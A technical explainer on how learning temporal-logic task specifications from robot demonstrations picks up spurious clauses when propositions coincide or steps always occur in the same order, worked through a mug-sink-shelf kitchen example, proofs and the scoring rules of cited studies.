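# Spurious Correlations Among Propositions in Demonstrations of Temporal Tasks

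## How a task formula is inferred from demonstrations

The success of a temporal task depends on a whole stretch of behaviour, not only on the final state. Examples include visiting every room of a building and putting the large plate on the table before the small one. A robot can learn such a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly, and write the result as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Researchers call this specification inference. If two facts about the world always occur together in the demonstrations, the recordings don't show which one the task depends on, and the inferred formula may contain the wrong one. The link between the two facts is then a spurious correlation.

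*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two ways to obtain a formula. Someone writes it, perhaps using structured English or a graphical tool, or a program learns it from examples of good (and possibly bad) behaviour. Learning is attractive because the person who knows the job often cannot write the logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method for such users, who can judge whether a delivery robot behaved properly but cannot write the rule as a formula. Once the formula exists, software can construct a controller that provably satisfies it, a reinforcement learner can use it as a reward signal, and a monitor can check later runs against it.

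A formula should also carry over to new surroundings better than a numerical reward does. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) describe a grid world in which a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava. The reward they learned from demonstrations led to a safe path, but when they removed one charging tile, the same reward made a path through the lava the best one. A formula that forbids lava avoids this problem, provided that it is the right formula. However, two facts that always occurred together can also stop doing so in new surroundings.

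### Propositions, labelling functions and traces

A proposition is a yes/no fact about the world at one moment, such as "the robot holds a mug". A robot's sensors produce positions, joint angles and images, and a labelling function turns these raw states into truth values for the propositions. The function is written L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of states, AP is the set of propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. For each state, L returns the set of propositions that are true in it.

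*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a table-setting experiment in which a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the demonstrators' wrists. Each piece had a proposition that was true when the piece lay within a set tolerance of its proper place. Another proposition turned false whenever a wrist came too close to the centrepiece. The experimenters wrote these rules by hand and gave them to the learner. Most work likewise assumes that the labelling function is given, although some systems learn it from images.

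No formula can distinguish two states with the same labels. A formula can depend on colour only if some proposition mentions it, and including such a proposition makes colour a possible source of confusion. The choice of propositions therefore determines in advance which mistakes the learner can make.

A trace is one demonstration written as a sequence of label sets. Tumova and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives from its charger in a laboratory to the kitchen, with the trace {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi} and so on. They start a new entry whenever a label changes; other researchers sample at fixed intervals. Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which originally described infinite sequences. Demonstrations are finite, so learners commonly use the finite-trace version that De Giacomo and Vardi examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic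 Logic on Finite Traces*.

Besides "and", "or" and "not", three operators of LTL matter here:

- F p ("eventually p") holds if p is true at one or more positions of the trace. F sink: the robot visits the sink at some time.
- G p ("always p") holds if p is true at every position. G (not lava): the robot never touches lava.
- p U q ("p until q") holds if q is true at some position and p is true at every position before it. (not shelf) U sink: the robot keeps away from the shelf until it has reached the sink.

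The formula (not shelf) U sink implies F sink, because U requires its right-hand side to become true eventually. A trace in which the robot visits neither the shelf nor the sink therefore violates the formula.

### A template for tasks

The space of all LTL formulas is very large, and many learners search only a part of it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), use a template with three parts, joined by "and":

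φ = φ_global and φ_eventual and φ_order

The global part lists what must hold throughout, as clauses of the form G p. The eventual part lists the steps the robot must complete, as clauses of the form F p. The third part lists orders between steps. "A before B" is written as the precedence clause (not B) U A, which means that B must not be complete until A is. Steps can also be conditional. At the dinner table, a soup bowl is required only if the meal includes soup, so its clause is "if the bowl is needed, then F bowl". The complete task there was to keep both wrists away from the centrepiece, place every piece the meal called for, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

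Once the template is fixed, learning a task means choosing which clauses to include. With eight pieces of tableware, there are eight possible F clauses and 28 pairs of pieces. For each pair, the task may require either piece to come first or leave the order open.

### What a successful run can and cannot show

The evidence for that choice usually includes only positive examples. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) define a demonstration as a trace that achieves the task in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, and the 2018 method of Shah and colleagues also assumes that every demonstration is acceptable. Negative examples can be dangerous to collect. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that collecting failures of a medical device or a self-driving car could mean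 injuring patients or hitting pedestrians.

A successful run can rule out a clause. If the robot did the job correctly and went to the shelf first, the task does not require going to the sink first. But a successful run that satisfies a clause does not show that the task requires it, because demonstrators also satisfy many conditions that are not part of the task. Suppose φ is the true formula and c is another clause that holds in every demonstration. Then "φ and c" fits the data as well as φ does. So does any formula weaker than φ, down to "true", which accepts every run. For this reason, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues call the problem ill-posed. They cite Gold's 1967 result that no learner can be sure of identifying formulas of this kind exactly from positive examples alone, however many it receives.

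Every learner needs a rule for choosing among the formulas that fit the demonstrations. When failed runs are available, learners commonly choose the smallest formula, as in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026). With successful runs only, the smallest formula is "true", which is useless because every run satisfies it, so learners favour more restrictive formulas instead. This avoids "true", but it also favours any clause that the demonstrations satisfied by accident.

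A learner can still infer the wrong formula when it is also given a few failed runs. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot with one good run, in which it visits region A and then region B, and one bad run, in which it starts in B and gets stuck in a dangerous region R. A learner may conclude that the robot must start in A and stay in B from the next moment on, which fits both runs. The developer only wanted the robot not to get stuck in R, but the learner added the requirement to start in A because the one good run happened to begin there.

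In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) prove that most fragments of LTL contain formulas that no finite set of finite traces, labelled good or bad, can single out. This happens even when the only operators are F and "and", because nesting them more deeply always gives another formula that fits the same traces. A template like the one above avoids this problem because it has finitely many clauses, and a finite set of labelled traces can always separate finitely many candidates. Whether the available traces do so depends on which runs the teacher chose to show.

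### A mug, a sink and a shelf

Consider a robot in a kitchen that must hold a mug, visit the sink and visit the shelf, in any order. The labelling function supplies four propositions: *mug* (the robot holds a mug), *red* (it holds something red), *sink* and *shelf* (it is at that place). The true formula is

F mug and F sink and F shelf.

The task requires the robot to hold the mug once, but not to carry it anywhere. The teacher gives two demonstrations. The only mug in the kitchen is red, and the teacher goes to the sink first out of habit.

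- Trace 1: {}, {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink}, {mug, red, shelf}
- Trace 2: {sink}, {}, {shelf}, {mug, red}

These runs do teach the robot something. The mug comes before both places in trace 1 and after both in trace 2, so the learner can discard every order between the mug and a place. Two regularities remain. *Mug* and *red* have the same truth value at every moment of both traces, which makes them coinciding propositions, and the sink always precedes the shelf. The four F clauses and the clause (not shelf) U sink allow 32 combinations, of which 24 differ in meaning (the precedence clause already includes F sink), and both traces satisfy all 24. One of them is

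F red and F sink and F shelf and ((not shelf) U sink).

A robot with this formula does its job well in the kitchen where the teacher recorded the demonstrations, but problems start when something changes.

| Situation | Robot with the true formula | Robot with the learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| The only mug is blue and nothing in the kitchen is red | Picks up the blue mug and visits both places | Finds no plan, since nothing can make *red* true |
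| A red bowl stands nearby and a blue mug further off | Fetches the mug and visits both places | Picks up the bowl, visits the sink, then the shelf, and counts the task as done |
| Someone blocks the sink for ten minutes | Goes to the shelf first and returns to the sink later | Stays away from the shelf until the sink is free |

The blue mug causes the most visible of these failures. A planner that searches exhaustively can establish that no plan satisfies the formula, and Tumova and colleagues describe what it might do next, such as revising the formula or looking for the plan that violates it least. A person would probably notice the failure. The red bowl causes a worse failure because nothing signals an error. The robot's behaviour satisfies the formula the planner received, as the planner guarantees. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that, for formulas translated from spoken or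 written instructions, the claim of correctness is relative to the specification and to the way its terms connect to the world. Correctness in this sense does not show that the specification expresses what the user meant.

The blocked sink distinguishes the two formulas only if the blockage is temporary. If the sink is blocked permanently, neither robot can succeed, because both formulas contain F sink.

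The example combines two kinds of correlation. The first is between propositions that are true together, such as *mug* and *red*, and can lead the learner to substitute one for the other. The second is between steps that always come in the same order, such as the sink before the shelf, and can lead the learner to add a precedence clause that isn't in the task. Both *F red* and *(not shelf) U sink* are spurious clauses, meaning that the demonstrations satisfy them but the task does not require them.

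Adding a precedence clause to a correct formula only shrinks the set of runs it accepts, so any run that satisfies the new formula is still a correct performance of the task. Shah and colleagues therefore call such orders "extra" rather than incorrect and say that they do not induce incorrect behaviour. That is true, but an extra order can still make the robot wait ten minutes at a sink for no reason, or give up. Replacing *mug* with *red* is different because the formula then accepts bad runs with a red bowl, as well as rejecting good ones with a blue mug.

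Failed runs help with only one of these mistakes. A run with the red bowl that is marked as a failure would contradict F red. Only a correct run that visits the shelf first can expose an extra precedence clause, because any run that fails the true formula also fails the stricter one.

An irrelevant proposition that varies freely need not mislead a learner. Fahim and colleagues report that Neider and Gavran added an unconstrained proposition to their traces, as a simulated nuisance signal, and still recovered the correct formulas. Regular patterns can mislead a learner, and people produce patterns they may not notice. In Shah and colleagues' table-setting study, six participants gave 71 demonstrations. The task did not specify an order for the fork and the spoon, but participants placed the fork first in all but four demonstrations. With one of the two prior distributions the experimenters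 tried, the top-ranked formula included "fork before spoon" as a requirement, since their scoring tolerates an occasional violation.

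## When two propositions are always true together

In the kitchen example, *mug* and *red* have the same truth value at every moment of both demonstrations. A short proof about LTL shows that neither a more elaborate formula nor more demonstrations of the same kind can reveal which of the two the task depends on. A learner must therefore choose between them on some other basis, and current learners use very different ones.

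### Why the traces cannot separate them

Suppose p and q coincide in a set of demonstrations, and let φ′ be the result of replacing some or all occurrences of p with q in any LTL formula φ. Then φ and φ′ have the same truth value at every position of every demonstration.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. It starts with single propositions and then shows that each way of building a longer formula preserves the property.

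- **Single propositions.** If φ is p, then φ′ is p or q, and these have the same truth value everywhere in the demonstrations. If φ is any other proposition, the replacement changes nothing.
- **"Not", "and", "or".** The truth value of "ψ and χ" at a position depends only on the truth values of ψ and χ at that position. If the replacement leaves those unchanged, it leaves "ψ and χ" unchanged. The same holds for "not" and "or".
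- **X ψ** ("ψ at the next position"). Its truth value at position i depends only on that of ψ at position i + 1, or on the fact that the trace has ended.
- **ψ U χ.** Its truth value at position i depends only on those of ψ and χ at position i and later, which the replacement leaves unchanged.

The proof needs no separate steps for F and G, since F ψ is short for "true U ψ" and G ψ is short for "not F (not ψ)". It has to cover all positions because X and U refer to later parts of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position, so a demonstration satisfies φ exactly when it satisfies φ′.

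So even a hundred demonstrations with the same red mug give no information about whether its colour matters. The proof also applies to failed runs, so they don't help either if the two propositions coincide in them. Allowing a richer set of formulas doesn't help, because the result holds for every LTL formula of any length. A similar result holds for two propositions that always have opposite truth values. If *gripper open* is false exactly when *holding* is true, a learner can replace *holding* with "not *gripper open*" without changing any verdict.

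### How many formulas fit equally well

If k propositions are always true together, there are k versions of F p, one for each proposition, and k is often larger than two. Suppose the red mug is also the only ceramic object in the kitchen and the only one with a handle. If each of the four properties (being red, being a mug, being ceramic and having a handle) has its own proposition, the demonstrations fit four versions of F mug equally well.

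If the learner may also combine clauses, it can require any non-empty selection of the k propositions, as in "F mug and F red". There are 2^k − 1 selections, or 15 for the mug's four properties. Allowing every combination of "and", "or" and "not" inside the F adds far more candidate formulas. A condition built from k coinciding propositions has the same truth value as *mug* throughout the demonstrations if it is true when all k are true and false when all k are false. The other 2^k − 2 combinations of truth values never occurred, so the condition may be either true or false for each. This gives 2^(2^k − 2) different conditions: 4 for two propositions, 64 for three and 16,384 for four.

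The replacement can also differ between occurrences of *mug*. If *mug* occurs in m places in the formula, there are k^m ways to fill them with the k coinciding propositions. Suppose the robot must hold the mug and must stay away from the shelf until it is holding the mug. *Mug* occurs twice in this task, so two coinciding propositions give four versions, including one in which a red object satisfies the first clause and a mug satisfies the second.

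When the true clause is F mug, F red can both reject correct runs and accept incorrect ones, but some of the formulas that combine the two propositions make only one of these errors. "F mug and F red" is stricter than the task and rejects some correct runs. "F (mug or red)" is looser and accepts a run with only a red bowl.

### When the agreement is only partial

Two propositions can be hard to tell apart even if they aren't always true together. Suppose every mug the robot holds in the demonstrations is red, but it sometimes holds other red things too. *Mug* then implies *red* at every recorded moment, so any demonstration that satisfies F mug also satisfies F red. Successful demonstrations of F mug therefore never rule out F red.

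More generally, if p implies q throughout the demonstrations, then replacing p by q cannot make a satisfied formula false, provided that p does not occur under a "not". Under a "not", q must imply p instead. Suppose a teacher always keeps the robot off wet floors, and every slippery floor in the recordings is wet. The demonstrations then satisfy both G (not wet) and G (not slippery), and a learner that chooses G (not slippery) will let the robot cross a wet floor that has good grip.

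The opposite implication can be more informative. Suppose every red thing the robot holds is a mug, but some of its mugs are blue. A run in which it holds only a blue mug satisfies F mug and violates F red. However, if the robot also picks up a red mug at some point in every run, F red remains consistent with the demonstrations.

Two propositions can even have the same value under F without ever being true together. In each run, the robot might carry a white mug first and a red bowl later. Every trace then satisfies both F mug and F red, but none satisfies F (mug and red). A learner that considers only F clauses cannot use the difference in timing.

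The template of Shah and colleagues uses only a little more of the timing. A clause F p depends only on whether p is ever true. A precedence clause (not B) U A depends only on whether A first becomes true no later than B. Two propositions that first become true at the same moment are therefore interchangeable in both kinds of clause, even if they differ afterwards. For example, the robot might pick up a red mug, put it down and then carry a red bowl around for ten minutes. *Red* is true long after *mug* has become false, but neither kind of clause can distinguish them. A richer formula language could, but many more candidate formulas would then fit the data.

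### Learners that prefer short formulas

Learners that are given failed runs and choose the smallest fitting formula need a measure of size. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) uses the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) describes modern LTL learners as searching for a minimum-size formula, and uses one as a black box in a method for tasks with time limits. Roy and Huang measure complexity by both size and temporal depth, the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another.

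F mug and F red each have a size of two and a depth of one, so neither measure favors one over the other. If the failed runs contain neither a mug nor anything red, both formulas also separate the good runs from the bad. The learner's answer then depends on details of the program, such as the order in which it tries the propositions. Ten Cate and colleagues distinguish finding a formula that fits a sample from having a sample that only one formula fits. Finding a small formula that fits is computationally hard (NP-complete for almost all standard fragments of LTL), but finding one does not show that no other formula fits.

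Preferring short formulas can also select the wrong proposition. Suppose the task is to hold a clean mug, F (mug and clean), and that in the recordings the robot holds something red exactly when it holds a clean mug. F red has two nodes and the true formula has four, so the shortest-formula rule always selects F red.

One remedy is to let the user name propositions that must appear in the formula, as Fahim and colleagues do, but this does not determine how the formula connects them. In one of their tests, the true rule was that the air conditioning must come on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied, and the user required the formula to mention the air conditioning and the occupancy. In three of four runs, the method returned a formula saying that the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied, which omits the temperature and reverses the implication. The experimenters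 had deliberately corrupted the traces, so coinciding propositions are not the only possible cause of the error.

Learners given only successful runs need a second criterion besides formula size. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, describes the one Roy and colleagues use. The user sets a maximum size, and the learner returns a formula within that limit that accepts every demonstration. No strictly stronger formula within the limit may also accept them all. Several formulas can meet this condition, but the learner returns only one.

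The maximum size then determines which formula the learner returns. Consider a learner that may use only F, "and", and the propositions *mug* and *red*, and that counts distinct subformulas, as Roy and colleagues do. With a maximum size of three, F mug and F red both qualify, since neither implies the other, and the choice is arbitrary. With a maximum size of four, F (mug and red) becomes available. It is stronger than either, so the learner must return it or an equivalent formula. A one-armed robot will then accept only a red mug. The user probably chose the limit to keep the formula readable, without thinking about colours.

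Their algorithms for LTL also generate artificial failures during the search by constructing runs that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects. These runs steer the search towards stronger formulas. But no teacher has judged them, so they add no information about whether the task requires a mug or something red.

Other systems keep everything that the demonstrations have in common. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026) applies this to 30 demonstrations of a robot arm moving an object past three boxes. For each phase of the movement and each box, the program lists candidate relations such as "above" and "right of". It discards those that any demonstration violates, then takes the two with the largest safety margins and joins them with "and". If the arm always passes both above and to the right of a box, both relations can enter the formula, even if the task requires only one. A large margin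 means that the demonstrations stayed far from violating the relation, which can happen because the task requires it or because the positions of the robot and the boxes make other routes awkward.

### Scores that reward extra clauses

Bayesian learners assign a probability to each candidate formula, by combining a prior probability with a likelihood that measures how well the formula explains the demonstrations. Many of them follow the size principle, which Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used to explain how people learn a concept from a few positive examples. If a hypothesis h covers |h| possible examples, and each of n examples is an independent random draw from them, the likelihood is

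P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n,

provided that h covers all the examples, and zero otherwise.

In Tenenbaum's experiment, people saw numbers between 1 and 100 that belonged to an unknown concept. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, they overwhelmingly chose "multiples of ten" over broader rules such as "even numbers". The range contains 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours the narrower rule by 5^4, or 625 to 1. Four random draws from the even numbers would be unlikely to all end in zero.

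The argument assumes that the teacher picks demonstrations at random from all the correct ways to do the task. A teacher showing how to hold a mug in a kitchen does not do this. If the only mug is red, red appears in every demonstration whether or not the task requires it, so seeing it every time is not evidence for F red.

Shah and colleagues adapted the size principle to formulas in 2018. Their complexity-based likelihood does not count the runs that a formula accepts, which would be difficult. It counts clauses instead. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of satisfied and violated clauses, and the method treats these as equally likely. For two formulas φ₁ and φ₂ that a demonstration satisfies, the likelihood ratio is

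P(demonstration | φ₁) / P(demonstration | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

Each additional satisfied clause therefore doubles the odds with every demonstration. The prior also makes inclusion more likely than not, since each candidate F or G clause is included independently with probability 0.8.

To apply this to the mug, suppose that ten demonstrations satisfy both F mug and F red, and hold the rest of the formula fixed. The prior odds for adding F red to F mug are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The ten demonstrations multiply these odds by 2^10 = 1,024, which gives 4,096 to 1. F mug alone and F red alone still tie exactly, as the substitution result requires, but the formula with both clauses is more probable than either.

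Shah and colleagues also tried a complexity-independent likelihood, which they took from a model that Tenenbaum had compared with the size principle. Each demonstration has likelihood 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε if it does not, where ε is a small number. The number of clauses makes no difference. When every candidate fits every run, the demonstrations leave the prior exactly as it was:

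| Clauses in the formula | Prior probability | After ten runs, complexity-based | After ten runs, complexity-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | under 0.001% | 4% |
| F mug only | 16% | 0.02% | 16% |
| F red only | 16% | 0.02% | 16% |
| Both | 64% | 99.95% | 64% |

Both likelihoods rank "F mug and F red" first, but for different reasons. In the complexity-independent case, the preference comes entirely from the inclusion probability of 0.8. At 0.5 all four options would tie, and below 0.5 the learner would favour including neither clause. The other options still have 36% of the probability, which shows that the data have not settled the question, and a system could use this as a reason to ask the teacher. The complexity-based likelihood hides this ambiguity by giving "F mug and F red" 99.95%.

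A robot that follows "F mug and F red" in a kitchen with a blue mug fetches the mug and also picks up something red. This is less harmful than following F red alone, because the robot still completes the task. For F clauses, including all the coinciding propositions ensures that the right one is among them. However, the robot does unnecessary work, and in a kitchen with nothing red it finds no plan.

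The complexity-based likelihood is weak because it assumes that all combinations of satisfied and violated clauses are equally likely. If the only red thing in the kitchen is the mug, no run there can satisfy F mug and violate F red, or the reverse. Two of the four combinations are impossible, so adding F red to F mug excludes no further runs, yet it still doubles the score. The same happens with clauses that are redundant by logic alone. For example, (not shelf) U sink already implies F sink. Adding F sink leaves the set of accepted runs unchanged but doubles the odds with each demonstration, so the score depends on how a formula is written as well as on what it means.

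Shah and colleagues recognise that a restrictive formula can gain favour as more demonstrations satisfy it. They answer that if the formula is wrong, a larger set of demonstrations is more likely to include one that violates it. This is a good answer for chance regularities, such as a teacher passing a table on the left three times. It does not help if the setting produces the regularity, as when the teacher records every demonstration in a kitchen with only one mug.

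Failed runs do little to correct the preference for the longer formula. In 2021 Shah and colleagues extended the likelihood to demonstrations marked as unacceptable. Under this likelihood, a failed run that violates both formulas slightly favours the shorter one. For the three-clause kitchen task and the same task plus F red, the factor is (8/7)/(16/15), or about 1.07. One successful run that satisfies both formulas shifts the odds towards the longer one by a factor of 2.

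### What the experiments found

The first evidence for the complexity-based likelihood comes from a simulated agent that visits numbered points on a plane while avoiding five threats. The simulator drew new positions for the threats in every demonstration. In the first scenario, where the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, the complexity-based likelihood recovered the complete task better than the complexity-independent one, which put too much weight on simple, uninformative formulas. A learner that never rewards restrictive formulas can therefore leave out clauses that the task requires.

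The results also depended on the prior over orders. Prior 2 shuffles the steps and cuts the sequence into chains, with an order inside each chain and none between chains. Prior 3 arranges the steps in trees, in which each step must precede all the steps below it, and tends to produce longer chains. In the first scenario, prior 2 recovered the exact task given enough demonstrations, while prior 3 had not done so after 30. In a second scenario, three of the five points had to come in a fixed order, and with either prior the true formula was among the top five after ten demonstrations. In a third, the task imposed no order, and the true formula ranked first with either prior after ten demonstrations, although prior 3 gave more weight to formulas with extra orders.

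These results support the defence that more data expose wrong clauses, but the test conditions favoured it. The threats were in new places each time, so an accidental regularity would soon fail to hold. No scenario included two propositions that were always true together.

The table-setting study used human demonstrators, who have habits, and inference with prior 3 produced a needless "fork before spoon" clause that four of the 71 demonstrations violated. With prior 2, the true formula was always among the top five. Shah and colleagues intended one violation to cancel the support of four satisfying demonstrations, but their printed penalty formula is ambiguous, so it does not give exact odds for this clause. The clause concerns order rather than two propositions that are always true together, but a scoring rule that can add a clause with four exceptions should give an even higher score to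 one with none.

The main result, a similarity of over 90% between the inferred and true formulas, can still include such errors. Similarity is the number of clauses the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. The true table-setting formula has 12 clauses, including the implied order of the large plate before the bowl. A formula with all 12 and one invented clause scores 12/13, or 92%. A formula with one correct clause replaced by a wrong one scores 11/13, or 85%, even though the robot may then do the wrong thing.

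The 2021 study also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander marked which of three objectives each exercise achieved, so the learner had examples of both success and failure. The third objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred formula included this limit, but it also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy aircraft and the strike aircraft to release their weapons. Shah and colleagues say the objective did not require these clauses and that the model included them because they often occurred together with success. The second objective was to destroy a target within a set time. Its formula required the friendly side to shoot down all enemy aircraft, a condition they also describe as seemingly unnecessary.

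Despite the extra clauses, the method did well in testing. Shah and colleagues divided the exercises into four groups and repeatedly trained the model on three and tested it on the fourth. On the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.877 for the third objective, its highest score among the three objectives, compared with 0.481 for the recurrent neural networks. But the test exercises came from the same simulated mission as the training exercises, where shooting down enemy aircraft and limiting losses tended to go together. If the friendly aircraft turned back early without losing anyone, they would achieve the third objective, but the formula would classify the exercise as a failure.

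### Comparing demonstrations with random behaviour

A learner can also consider what else could have happened in the place where the teacher gave the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ask how often a robot would satisfy a formula if it chose its actions at random. Let a be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy φ, and let b be the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy φ in the same environment. The score of φ is

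score(φ) = exp(n · D(a, b)) if a ≥ b, and 0 otherwise,

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from the random one. The condition a ≥ b excludes formulas that the demonstrator satisfies less often than expected by chance. If all the demonstrations satisfy φ, then a = 1 and the score reduces to (1/b)^n. This has the same form as Tenenbaum's likelihood, with the random success rate in place of the concept's size.

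The score favours F red over F mug whenever random behaviour makes *red* true less often than *mug*. For example, suppose a kitchen has ten objects and a random run picks up exactly one of them, each equally likely. The teacher picks up the same red mug in all ten demonstrations, and the true task is F mug.

| Objects in the kitchen | Random run holds a mug | Random run holds something red | Highest score |
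|---|---|---|---|
| One red mug, nine objects that are neither red nor mugs | 1/10 | 1/10 | F mug, F red and "F mug and F red" tie |
| One red mug, four red bowls, five others | 1/10 | 1/2 | F mug, tied with "F mug and F red" |
| One red mug, four blue mugs, five others | 1/2 | 1/10 | F red, tied with "F mug and F red" |
| One red mug, two blue mugs, two red bowls, five others | 3/10 | 3/10 | "F mug and F red" alone |

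In the second kitchen, the score favours F mug over F red by a factor of 5^10, or nearly ten million to one. This is the right result, because a teacher who only needed something red would be very unlikely to ignore the bowls ten times. In the third kitchen, the score favours F red over F mug by the same factor. That inference is also reasonable if the teacher had no other reason to choose the red mug, since picking the same one of five mugs ten times is very unlikely by chance. It is wrong if the teacher chose the red mug because it was at the front of the cupboard. The score compares deliberate behaviour only with uniformly random actions, so it doesn't account for habits of convenience.

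In the first kitchen, adding F red to F mug does not raise the score, because the formulas with and without it accept the same runs there. The score thus avoids the double counting of the complexity-based likelihood, which would favor the extra clause by 4,096 to 1 in all four kitchens. But the score still cannot distinguish the two formulas, which accept different runs in a kitchen with blue mugs.

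Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when the same demonstrations satisfy a series of formulas, each implying the next, the most restrictive formula always has the highest score. An accidental clause therefore gains support if random behaviour often violates it. In their test, the method searched 930 candidate formulas using five demonstrations in a grid world and found exactly the intended rule, which was to dry off before recharging if wet. The four propositions in that test stood for different tile colours, so no two could be true together.

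The method needs a model of the environment and uses a simple model of the demonstrator. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces that simple model with one of a demonstrator who can respond to accidents such as slipping. The paper compares eight formulas built from three requirements: avoid lava, reach a charging tile, and do not recharge while wet. The true task was all three together, and five of the six demonstrations achieved it. On a logarithmic scale where the formula "true" scores 0, the full task scored 27 and the next best formula, which left out the lava requirement, scored 15.

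The lava clause alone scored −22, although adding it to the other two clauses raised the score by 12. A clause's value in this model therefore depends on the rest of the formula, which is more realistic than a fixed doubling. But every candidate contained only requirements of the true task, so the comparison could not show how a spurious clause affects the score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider good prior probabilities essential to avoid overfitting, but leave open how to set them.

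A more recent method applies the random comparison to each clause separately. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, infer rules for arranging objects in a box, such as "all apples lie east of all cans". Their program first collects the rules that every demonstration satisfies, leaving out any that logically follow from a rule it has already kept. It then moves the objects to random positions many times to estimate the probability that the demonstrations would satisfy each rule by chance. It adds a rule to the final formula if this probability is below 0.05.

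Such a test can remove rules that almost any arrangement satisfies, but it does not distinguish between two descriptions of the same deliberate act. In the fourth kitchen above, a random run satisfies F mug and F red with probability 0.3 each. The chance of satisfying a given clause unintentionally in all three demonstrations is therefore 0.3³ = 0.027. Both clauses pass, since neither logically implies the other, even though the teacher cared only about the mug.

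## When one step always comes first

In both kitchen demonstrations, the teacher visited the sink before the shelf, so a learner that favours restrictive formulas adds the clause (not shelf) U sink. A single correct run in the opposite order would refute this clause, so false orders are easier to expose than coinciding propositions. But demonstrators often repeat the same order, so the demonstrations may not include such a run.

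*Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments* (Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues, 2007) gives two reasons why one step may precede another in a demonstration. The task may require that order, as when a robot has to open the fridge before taking something out. Or the steps may be independent, and the demonstrator had to choose some order because they couldn't do both at once. A run of n steps satisfies n(n − 1)/2 precedence clauses, one for each pair of steps, and the run alone doesn't show which reason applies to which pair.

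### Why demonstrators repeat an order

The layout of the room is one cause. People setting a table can fetch most items in any order, but Wenzl and Schultheis (2020), in *Optimality and Space in Weakly Constrained Everyday Activities*, found that they tend to save effort. In their model, a person always fetches the item with the lowest cost next:

cost = d^k · c

Here d is the distance to the item. The exponent k is slightly below 1 for things that should go on the table early, such as a placemat (0.9) or an empty plate (0.95). The factor c is 1.2 for items in a closed cupboard or drawer. With these values, the model matched the observed order in nearly all of 19 recordings of four people in one kitchen. It also beat a random baseline on most of 16 videos that other people recorded in their own homes. Every teacher who works in a particular room is likely to follow an order that saves steps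 there, so recruiting more teachers may not help.

The layout can also hide an order that the task does require. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a robot that must visit region 1 before region 2. If the shortest path passes through region 1 first anyway, the path is the same with and without the requirement. A detour to reach region 1 first is evidence of the requirement, because a demonstrator who wants a short path would otherwise have no reason to make it.

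Their learner assumes that each demonstration has a cost within a known factor of the lowest-cost correct run. It rejects any formula that a much lower-cost path would satisfy, then returns the shortest remaining formula. It therefore leaves out a precedence clause when following the order adds no cost. This avoids many false orders, but the learner can also omit a required order that happened to be convenient in the demonstrations.

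Habit makes some orders more common than others even when people vary them. Dreher and Asfour, in *Learning Temporal Task Models from Human Bimanual Demonstrations*, used recordings of six people who each prepared muesli ten times. The only order they needed to follow was to cut the banana before pouring the slices into the bowl, which leaves 12 valid sequences of the four subtasks. The recordings contain eight of these, and the three most common account for 42 of the 60 runs. In 44 runs, people cut the banana before pouring the milk. At that rate, five independent runs would all show these two steps in the same order with probability 0.21, compared with 0.06 if people chose the order at random.

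Handedness could have a similar effect if, for example, right-handed teachers usually start with the object on their right. Dreher and Asfour leave the hand out of their task model so that it can combine demonstrations by left- and right-handed people. This helps if the group includes both, but if every teacher is right-handed, the order stays constant and the model omits a possible reason for it.

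Instructions can fix the order too. A teacher who reads the steps from a recipe card will probably follow the card even where the recipe allows other orders. Instructions can also create variety. *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos* (Seminara, Farinella and Furnari, 2025) uses three video datasets to learn which steps must precede which. In two of them, the participants followed sequences sampled from the correct task graph. The best method's precision, the share of learned preconditions that were correct, was 86% on one of these two datasets and 89% on the other.

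For the third dataset, ten annotators decided on the preconditions without seeing the videos, and precision was only 72%. Seminara and colleagues think false preconditions probably arise because videos tend to show the most common ways of doing a task. The lower precision is weak evidence for this, because the third dataset covers different activities and the annotators may have missed some real preconditions.

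### How often chance produces a false order

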